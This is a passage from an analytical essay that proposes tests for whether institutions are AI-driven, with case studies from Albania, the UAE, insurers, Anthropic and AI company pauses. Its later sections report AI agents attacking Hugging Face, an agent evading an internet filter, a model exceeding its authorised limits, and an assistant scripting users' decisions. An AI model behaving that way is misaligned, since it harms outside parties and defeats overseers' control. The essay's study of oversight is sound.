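People can effectively override a system if they reject its output when they should and the rejection has an effect. A low override rate can't show whether they reject what they should. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, recommends recording how long reviews take, what errors they find, and how often reviewers approve something wrong (the false acceptance rate). Recording how many requests each reviewer receives would also help. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that people who must approve too many steps may approve them out of habit. It borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of someone who has no real control over a decision and is there to take the blame.

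The monarch fails this test. If he refused to sign an ordinary bill, Parliament and the ministers would almost certainly prevail, and he could lose his throne. People can overrule traffic lights, however, since a police officer can wave cars through a red light and engineers can reprogram the signals.

The warning system is much harder to test. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. He was right, but one success doesn't establish how often officers would recognize a false alarm. Even if officers recognized all of 300 simulated false alarms, the military could only be about 95% confident that they would believe fewer than one in a hundred. Officers who suspect a drill may also behave more calmly than they would in a real emergency.

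Testing whether military commanders can recognise bad AI advice under pressure may become more urgent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American strategy for using AI to organise and analyse information for commanders more quickly, part of which would bring nuclear command and control into the same network. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those were older models in a game, so the experiment doesn't show what a current system would tell a real commander, but it is a reason to test how commanders handle bad advice.

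Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors have had an easier task. Under a 1987 treaty, they had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, and could do so with a device that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI, and nobody can tell from an official's signature whether the official considered the case.

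A test of officials' understanding would not reliably show whether they are in control. Kulveit and colleagues' measure of how complex the law has become is a crude test of this kind. A better one would ask officials to predict what their software will do in new cases and to explain why. Few councillors understand how their city times its traffic lights, so they would do badly on such a test, but they could still be in control. Officials who did well could still be powerless. The monarch may read every government paper and understand policy better than some ministers, yet he can't change it. The people who staff a warning system may know exactly how it works but have only minutes to respond. A guardian could explain each of its refusals to people who had no means of reversing them.

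What people understand matters more. The operator in the software case study needed to know what each reviewing agent had observed, what its report could establish, and what she could safely do as a result, but she didn't need to follow every choice about the code. This understanding is worth measuring because it makes refusal effective, but it can't show who is in charge.

### Taking back the work and changing the aims

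Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask whether delegation is "reversible in practice" or whether people merely keep a nominal right to end it. They list what the ability to intervene depends on:

- whether people can find the process that is causing the trouble;
- whether they can see what it is doing;
- whether somebody has effective authority to stop it;
- whether they can isolate the relevant parts;
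- how many important functions depend on it;
- whether there is an independent fallback.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no way to combine these into a score. An agency can measure some of them directly, for instance by timing how long staff take to find and isolate a fault during an exercise. *HAIF* adds a useful register of every task a team has handed to AI, with the reasons and the results so far. It also says people should be able to take a task back without stigma, because organisations under pressure to produce more tend to keep delegating more.

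Asking whether people could take a task back works well for most of the hard cases. A city could put police officers at its main junctions if the lights failed, though traffic would be slower. The monarch could not take government back from his ministers, and people could not take back control of their lives from a guardian that thought this would harm them. The test works less well for the warning system, because the military could quickly switch it off but could not undo a war the system had started. An analyst therefore also has to ask whether people could undo what happens before they take a task back.

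The remaining test is whether people control the aims. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as part of meaningful agency, which they describe as the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. One way to measure control over aims is to change one and see whether outcomes change. If a parliament relaxes the rules for disability benefit, expecting 30,000 more awards a year, and only 12,000 follow, the law has had 40% of its intended effect. Ministries often fell short in this way before AI, so the figure is useful only when compared with results from similar reforms that people carried out.

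A parliament also needs to check aims that nobody wrote down, such as those a supplier has trained into a model. Park notes that theories of delegation usually assume an organisation can revise its own boundaries when it wants to, but an organisation that buys its model may not be able to.

The guardian fails the test of aims because it refuses people's requests exactly when their aims differ from its own. A city council that wants to give buses priority at traffic lights can do so. The warning system passes because people chose its aim and still want it. The danger is that it will fail to achieve that aim.

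| Test | Traffic lights | Monarch and ministers | Warning system | Guardian AI | Chatbot mayor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Right, if one counts who wrote the decision |
| Difference to outcomes | Right, if compared with police officers | Right | Right only with a simulated alarm | Right, if one measures the guarantee lost | Right |
| Effective override | Right | Right | Unclear without many drills | Right | Right |
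| Understanding | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Reversibility | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Control over aims | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |

The entries show whether each test gives the sensible answer. The warning system is the hardest case for the tests because it exercises its power in one rare event, while most of them measure ordinary days. Systems like it need a separate check of the worst they could do, however well the rest of the society scores.

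### A million claims

The tests can give different results for a more ordinary institution, such as an imaginary agency where software drafts decisions on 1,000,000 claims a year. Officials spend 80,000 hours reviewing the drafts, or 4.8 minutes per claim, and change 2% of them. In a trial on a random sample, officials who had not seen the drafts reached a different decision from the software on 15% of claims. An official needs an hour to decide a claim unaided. Parliament can still change the rules.

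Even if reviewers only change drafts that unaided officials would have rejected, in another 13% of cases the software's answer stands although unaided officials would have chosen differently. This affects at least 130,000 people a year.

| Test | Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | Software drafts every decision, and 98% of drafts stand | AI-driven |
| Difference to outcomes | At least 13% of claims end differently than if officials had decided alone | A large effect, but far from a majority |
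| Effective override | Reviewers change at most 2 in every 15 drafts that officials alone would have decided differently | Weak |
| Understanding | The figures don't show this, though 4.8 minutes leaves little time for it | Unknown |
| Reversibility | The staff could decide 8% of claims without the software | Fails in the short run |
| Control over aims | Parliament can change the rules | Passes, if decisions change with them |

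To find out who is deciding claims, the agency has to change the software's answers and see what its reviewers do. A defender of the agency could point to the 13% and say that officials still decide most claims, since they would have given the same answer in 85% of cases anyway, but the judge who copied her colleague would also have given the same answer. The best evidence in the figures is that at least 13 of 15 disputed drafts, or about 87%, stand. If reviewers were just as passive when the software got an easy claim wrong, the software would settle nearly nine claims in ten. They would probably do better, because a mistake in an easy claim is easier to spot. The agency can only find out by planting such mistakes, and until it does, the sensible presumption is that its decisions are AI-driven.

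Some of the 130,000 altered outcomes reflect ordinary disagreement that two officials would also have with each other. How much the outcomes matter may also depend on their direction. If half of these claimants lose benefits that officials would have granted and the other half gain benefits that officials would have refused, total spending may hardly change. But if 110,000 lose and 20,000 gain, the software has reduced the number of successful claims by 90,000, a change Parliament never voted for. Parliament would then control the written rules but not how strictly the agency applies them.

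The agency also can't fix its reviews by managing its staff better. Even if it knew exactly which 150,000 drafts its officials would dispute, reviewing them at an hour each would take 150,000 hours, and the officials have 80,000. If they ignored all the undisputed claims, they could properly decide just over half of the disputed ones.

Assuming each official works 1,600 hours a year, the agency has 50 officials and would need 625 to do without the software. With its current staff and no software, about 77,000 more claims would go undecided every month. The agency therefore depends heavily on the software, but Parliament may still be able to find faults and force the supplier to correct them, or another supplier may be able to take over quickly. The reading for aims therefore deserves the most attention, because it is the main reason to think that people could still correct the agency's decisions.

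### The heap and the point of no return

Suppose the agency had automated its million claims one at a time. It was not AI-driven before the first claim was automated, and automating one more claim can't make an agency AI-driven. It seems to follow that the agency could automate all million claims without becoming AI-driven, which is absurd.

This is the heap paradox, which ancient writers attributed to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, yet heaps exist. Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, but that we can't know the number. Kit Fine proposed in a 1975 paper that there are many acceptable places to draw the line. On his view, it is true that some number marks the line, but not true of any particular number that it does. Other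 philosophers hold that "this is a heap" becomes truer by degrees.

All of them accept that one grain is not a heap and that a million grains, suitably piled, are a heap. The lack of an obvious line is therefore no reason to think that nothing has changed. An agency manager who automates one more type of claim each month, on the grounds that one more can't matter, is relying on the premise that leads to the paradox's absurd conclusion.

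This kind of vagueness affects where a society starts to count as mainly AI-driven. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to worry about is the point of no return. He defines this as the day when people trying to make AI safer "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He says it could come years before more visible milestones, such as the deployment of AI that surpasses people at everything.

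The same thing could happen on a small scale in the agency. Suppose that the government could tolerate a backlog for two years, and that only officials who decided claims before the software arrived can train new ones. Each can train ten people a year, so the agency needs 29 trainers to replace the missing 575 officials in time. It starts with 50, and five retire every year, which leaves 30 after four years and 25 after five. The agency passes its point of no return through retirements during the fifth year, while its law, software and override rate stay the same. The public might discover the problem only ten years later, when the supplier triples its price.

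Only the reversibility test would give any warning in this example, and only if somebody counted the trainers. The other five tests measure how the agency currently works, and it works just as well after the fifth year as before.

This tipping point isn't perfectly sharp either. If the government could tolerate a backlog for three years instead of two, 20 trainers would be enough and the agency would have more time. Whether people can take work back depends on how much disruption they could tolerate, and reasonable people will disagree about that. But once they agree on a limit, the date is a matter of fact that they can calculate in advance.

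A whole society is unlikely to have one such date. It may lose the ability to process benefit claims without AI in one decade and the ability to run its courts without AI in another, or never. People's influence could also decline over several years with no single decisive day. Kokotajlo's idea is still useful then, because it directs attention to the last time when action would work. That time comes much sooner for a remedy that takes ten years, such as training a new generation of judges, than for one that takes a month.

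### One line or a profile

The six tests can give different results for the same agency, and a society has thousands of agencies, companies and courts. Averaging the results would hide important differences. If licence applications and criminal cases were equally common, a country where AI decides 90% of the applications and none of the criminal cases would have the same average as one where it decides 45% of each. Most people would think the second country had the much more serious problem.

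A profile that gives a separate result for each test in each domain is a more informative way to describe a society. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, gives some support to this. Participants separately judged how much of the work AI should carry out, how closely people should stay involved, how far AI should take the lead, and who should have authority over important decisions. These are preferences about AI in everyday life and work, not measurements of who is in control. But they show that people can want AI to do nearly all of a task without wanting it to have the final say, and a single scale of automation can't represent both preferences.

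A single decision can also be partly delegated. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* represents the degree of delegation as a weight between 0 and 1, used to average the AI's recommendation with that of an independently checked method. If the AI recommends a monthly payment of £400, the other method recommends £300, and the AI's weight is 0.7, the claimant receives £370. An agency that worked this way could use the weight to measure its dependence on the AI. This makes sense for amounts of money but not for verdicts, because a court can't average a conviction with an acquittal.

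A profile should also cover how domains affect one another. For example, Kulveit and colleagues would track AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation, because these are ways to turn economic power into political power and vice versa. Repeating the profile over time would show which way a society was moving, but not how far it would go. Jedlička observes that gradual scenarios tend to assume uninterrupted technical progress, and an analyst who extrapolated a rising trend would make the same assumption.

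The main objection to a profile is that no one may ever have to act on it. Officials can point to whichever measure looks best, and a minister facing dozens of numbers can put off a decision until next year's figures arrive. Laws need definite thresholds, even somewhat arbitrary ones. But each threshold can trigger the remedy for one particular weakness, so no single threshold has to settle whether a whole society is AI-driven.

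For instance, Parliament could require the imaginary agency to suspend automatic drafting for any type of claim in which reviewers missed more than a fifth of planted errors. It could require an outside investigation if a rule change had less than half of its intended effect. It could also require the agency to start hiring whenever it had fewer than 35 people able to train others, which is six more than it needs. With five retirements a year, the agency would fall below 35 in its fourth year, before the point of no return in its fifth.

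## Does any society meet these tests today?

The example of the imaginary agency included every figure the tests need, but real institutions publish few of them. This section therefore has to assess societies as of late 2026 one domain at a time, using whatever evidence exists. It starts with Albania because an AI system there has the title of minister.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot that had been helping people use the government's online services since January. The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders* reported a promise that Diella would make all decisions on public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts. A month later, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence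 that it had played a real part in any decision. It still greeted visitors to the government portal and gave simple answers. The president had approved a cabinet of 16 without listing Diella, and had made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister".

Little had changed a year later. According to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026), the head of the public procurement agency told the reporting network BIRN that the project was still in development and officials had barely finished writing its technical specifications. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported that Diella presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message in November 2026. Rama then announced a second AI system, Gjoni, intended to focus on procurement. An undated government notice, the Media and Information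 Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, sets a target of autumn the following year for introducing AI into procurement.

Diella is therefore very close to the chatbot mayor, with a title but no documented power. Someone who looked only at titles would conclude that AI had entered the Albanian government, but no tender decisions by Diella are on record yet.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the president's decrees that concern Diella. The court refused on 8 October 2026, mostly on procedural grounds. It held that the decrees were addressed to one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rule it could review. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) sets out the reasons, which the court published a month later. The court described Diella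 as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It added that AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers the law gives officials, and that whoever holds a power remains responsible for how it is used. It also said officials must be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. Two judges would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

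The ruling settles who has formal authority but can't determine who will have real authority once the system works. If Diella one day ranks the bids and an official signs the ranking without reading it, the official will be responsible, as the court requires, but the software will have picked the winner.

Rama has offered a safeguard against this. He says in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* that anyone with concerns will be able to follow the process and check it by hand. This could work better than a benefits claimant's appeal, because a company that loses a large contract can usually afford a lawyer.

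But checking a calculation doesn't reveal whether someone chose the method to suit a particular bidder. Suppose one company scores 90 for price and 60 for quality, and its rival scores 70 and 85. If price counts for 60% of the total, the first company wins by 78 to 76. If price and quality count equally, the rival wins by 77.5 to 75. The loser could check every sum and find no errors, even though whoever set the weights had decided the result.

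IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Nothing so far suggests that anyone used Diella itself to break the rules. In a recorded speech to parliament, the avatar said that it had no personal ambitions or interests, but Albanians still have reason to ask who controls it.

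### Advice to cabinets, courts and insurers

The United Arab Emirates has announced larger plans. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help draft and update laws, and said this could make lawmaking up to 70% faster. In June its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026, and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies.

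An adviser has no vote, so in principle ministers can reject whatever the system recommends. The drafting office could matter more than the seat in cabinet, because it writes the options ministers choose from. These announcements establish what the systems are allowed to do. Judging how much they decide would require knowing how often ministers depart from the advice and how much of each draft remains in the final version.

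Even if the ministers kept full control, ordinary Emiratis would have little say. The country's Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected, can discuss bills but can't block them.

Elsewhere, officials have begun to use AI without giving it an official title. Schneier and Sanders mention a Colombian judge who in 2023 became the first to use AI publicly to help make a ruling, and an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, who began asking AI for second opinions on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes. Newsom's use is clearly advisory, because the AI addresses one point in a case and he can compare its answer with dictionaries and the lawyers' arguments.

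The first law written entirely by AI was a city ordinance about stolen water meters, passed in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 2023. A councillor had ChatGPT write it and told his colleagues only after they had approved it. But he had chosen its aim, and any of his colleagues could read the law and propose to repeal it. By the tests, AI did the work while people kept control, though his colleagues had good reason to feel misled.

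American health insurance is a stronger candidate. Schneier and Sanders report that private insurers widely use algorithms to review, approve and deny treatment, including for patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance scheme for older people. Those plans' decisions affect about thirty million Americans. A denial matters far more to a patient than the wording of an ordinance, and the patient's doctor has already recommended the treatment, so the software's decision can be compared with a human's.

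Wide use doesn't establish that algorithms settle most of these decisions. An insurer might let software approve simple requests and send every doubtful one to a doctor, so that the software handles most requests but doctors make nearly all the difficult decisions. Or doctors might sign whatever denials the software proposes. An insurer could distinguish the two cases by getting blind second opinions on a random sample of requests. Until someone publishes such a comparison, we can conclude only that AI may settle outcomes here.

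### Firms, code and research

Most American firms do not yet report using AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 22% did in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same question. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) discuss the figures.

The survey measures AI use, which is the weakest sense in which people call a society AI-driven. It counts a bakery that asks a chatbot to write an advertisement the same as a bank that lets software choose its borrowers. If AI settled a tenth of the important decisions in each firm that uses it, and all firms mattered equally, it would settle about 2% of important decisions across all firms. The true figure could be much higher because large firms matter more than small ones, but the survey data aren't enough to calculate it.

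AI does far more of the work at software companies. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its products or internal systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

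Both companies sell AI and supplied their own figures. Even if the figures are exact, they show who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do. Engineers can make that decision without writing the code, just as a novelist can dictate a book to a secretary, but only as long as the engineers understand the code they accept. An engineer who has to approve five times as much code as before will have less time to read each line.

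In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. This covers work that Anthropic labels AL4, where Claude takes the lead and people supervise. It does not mean that Claude runs a quarter of the company or chose the goals of a quarter of the research.

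Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which could easily bias the results in Claude's favor. But a constant bias can't explain the rise. If the raters wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people had led, the February figure would have been about 10%, when it was less than 1%. The bias would have to have grown between February and August. That could have happened if Anthropic changed the raters, or if people and Claude began sharing work in ways that are harder to classify. Outside experts could check by rating a sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

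If the figure is right, AI leads a large minority of the work in one of the most automated workplaces in the world. This falls short of "mainly", even at a company with strong reasons to use its own product. The speed of the change is more striking than the level, but two readings six months apart are a poor basis for a forecast. The index also doesn't measure whether the staff could carry on at a bearable pace without Claude.

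### Deference in private life

People can also hand over decisions about their own lives to AI. *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, using an analysis tool that finds patterns without exposing what individual users wrote. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower a user in one of three ways. A conversation might lead her to believe something false, or to adopt a value judgement that isn't really her own. She might also let the AI make a decision, or take an action, that depends on her values. In their example, someone who cares about a forest asks an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment doesn't express what she thinks.

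Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or at most 1,500 in the sample. About one in 300 conversations showed severe user vulnerability, which doesn't disempower anyone by itself but makes the other problems more likely. Rates were substantially higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health.

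Some of these conversations are disturbing. In one group, users called the assistant "Master" or "owner" and asked its permission for basic decisions about their daily routines, money and physical safety. In another, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, and the assistant gave them complete messages with instructions such as waiting three or four hours before sending them.

A small rate can still affect many people. The researchers cite 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. If each had one conversation a week and one in 2,000 conversations carried a severe risk, that would be 400,000 conversations every week. This is only an illustration, since ChatGPT's users and answers may differ from Claude's.

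The rates measure potential harm because researchers can rarely see what someone does after closing the chat. A user who receives a script for leaving her husband may send it, rewrite it or forget about it. There was some direct evidence of harm, including cases where people sent messages the AI had drafted and came back regretting it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

Users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Some may have wanted to defer, but a company that trains its assistant to earn approval can't rely on low ratings to detect when people are giving up too much.

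The study's definition also leaves out things that matter to the larger question. It doesn't treat deference as disempowering in itself, nor the loss of a skill, such as navigating by the stars, that people no longer need to live by their values. Those choices are reasonable for a study of individual conversations, but someone who consults an AI about every meal, job and friendship, and always gets advice that suits her, would count as empowered even if she could no longer choose without it. Much the same would be true of the people under Krook's guardian, as long as they never asked for anything it refused. The researchers also studied single conversations, so they could not follow a person's growing reliance over months.

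Private deference could still become a public problem. The researchers expect that people will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, while their human members act on values that aren't quite their own, a growing share of important work will reflect values that nobody holds. Conversations on one company's website can't show whether this has begun.

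### The pauses of 2026

Most of the evidence so far is about whether AI determines outcomes. The clearest evidence on whether people can stop AI comes from the companies that build it.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had likely carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

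OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported a wider pause of the company's most capable models. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

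These decisions count against the strongest version of the drift argument, in which competition prevents anyone from stopping. Two fierce rivals each gave up weeks of work on their most valuable products. But the pauses were short or recent, and each company decided for itself when to stop and when it would be safe to resume.

They are also weak evidence that a society could withdraw AI from daily use. Delaying a new system is much easier than removing one that people already rely on. No hospital or benefits office had organised its work around GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had not released it. A trial without a system already in use, like the benefits office's four-week trial, would be much better evidence.

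The July attack also exposed a weakness in the power to stop. Like Wiener's factory owner, OpenAI could have shut everything down at any time during those three days, but it did not know that its agents were attacking anyone.

### What experts expect

Some people think the more important changes are still to come. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports a survey of 386 technology experts by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, conducted between December 2025 and February 2026. Of these experts, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and society's main systems within ten years. Fifty-six percent thought that once this had happened, AI would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions, and another 24% thought it would do so for nearly half.

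This is a collection of opinions, and Anderson and Rainie call it non-scientific. The center invited more than 4,000 experts, so fewer than one in ten replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. The question also combines influence and control, which the tests keep separate. A weather forecast influences whether someone takes an umbrella, but it doesn't control her. An expert who expects AI to be as common as weather forecasts could have given the same answer as one who expects it to rule.

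The experts were also divided on how resilient people would be, with about half expecting them to be somewhat to very resilient and 45% expecting only a little resilience or none. In their essays, many predicted that most people would accept AI's influence passively and feel no need to resist it. Of the 197 essayists who said how they wrote their answers, about a quarter had used AI for at least part of the work.

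### Verdicts by domain

This evidence does not establish that any country as a whole is AI-driven or at the mercy of AI. The conclusions differ by domain, and several depend on figures that the institutions involved could collect.

| Domain | Does AI settle most important outcomes? | Could people take the work back? | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian procurement | No, the system is still in development | Yes, because officials still do the work | How often officials change its rankings, once it produces any |
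| Emirati lawmaking | Unproven, since its announced role is advisory | Probably, while ministries keep experienced drafters | How much AI drafting and advice ministers adopt unchanged |
| Courts and legislatures | Not in the known cases | Yes in those cases | How many judges and legislators use AI without disclosing it |
| Medicare Advantage | Possibly | Unknown | What doctors decide without seeing the software's answer |
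| American firms | Unlikely, since most do not report using AI | Most have nothing to take back | Which decisions AI makes in the firms that use it |
| Research at Anthropic | Not by its own index | Some of it, as the pauses suggest | Outside ratings, and how fast staff work without Claude |
| Private life | No sign of it in most conversations | Unknown for the heaviest users | What people do after the conversation, over months or years |

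The table may understate the role of machines because most of its evidence concerns recent AI, while governments have used both people and software to run benefit programmes for decades. A full count would have to include the older systems that meet the OECD's definition. Including them would probably add many more decisions that no official examines, but also many fixed rules like the pension formula.
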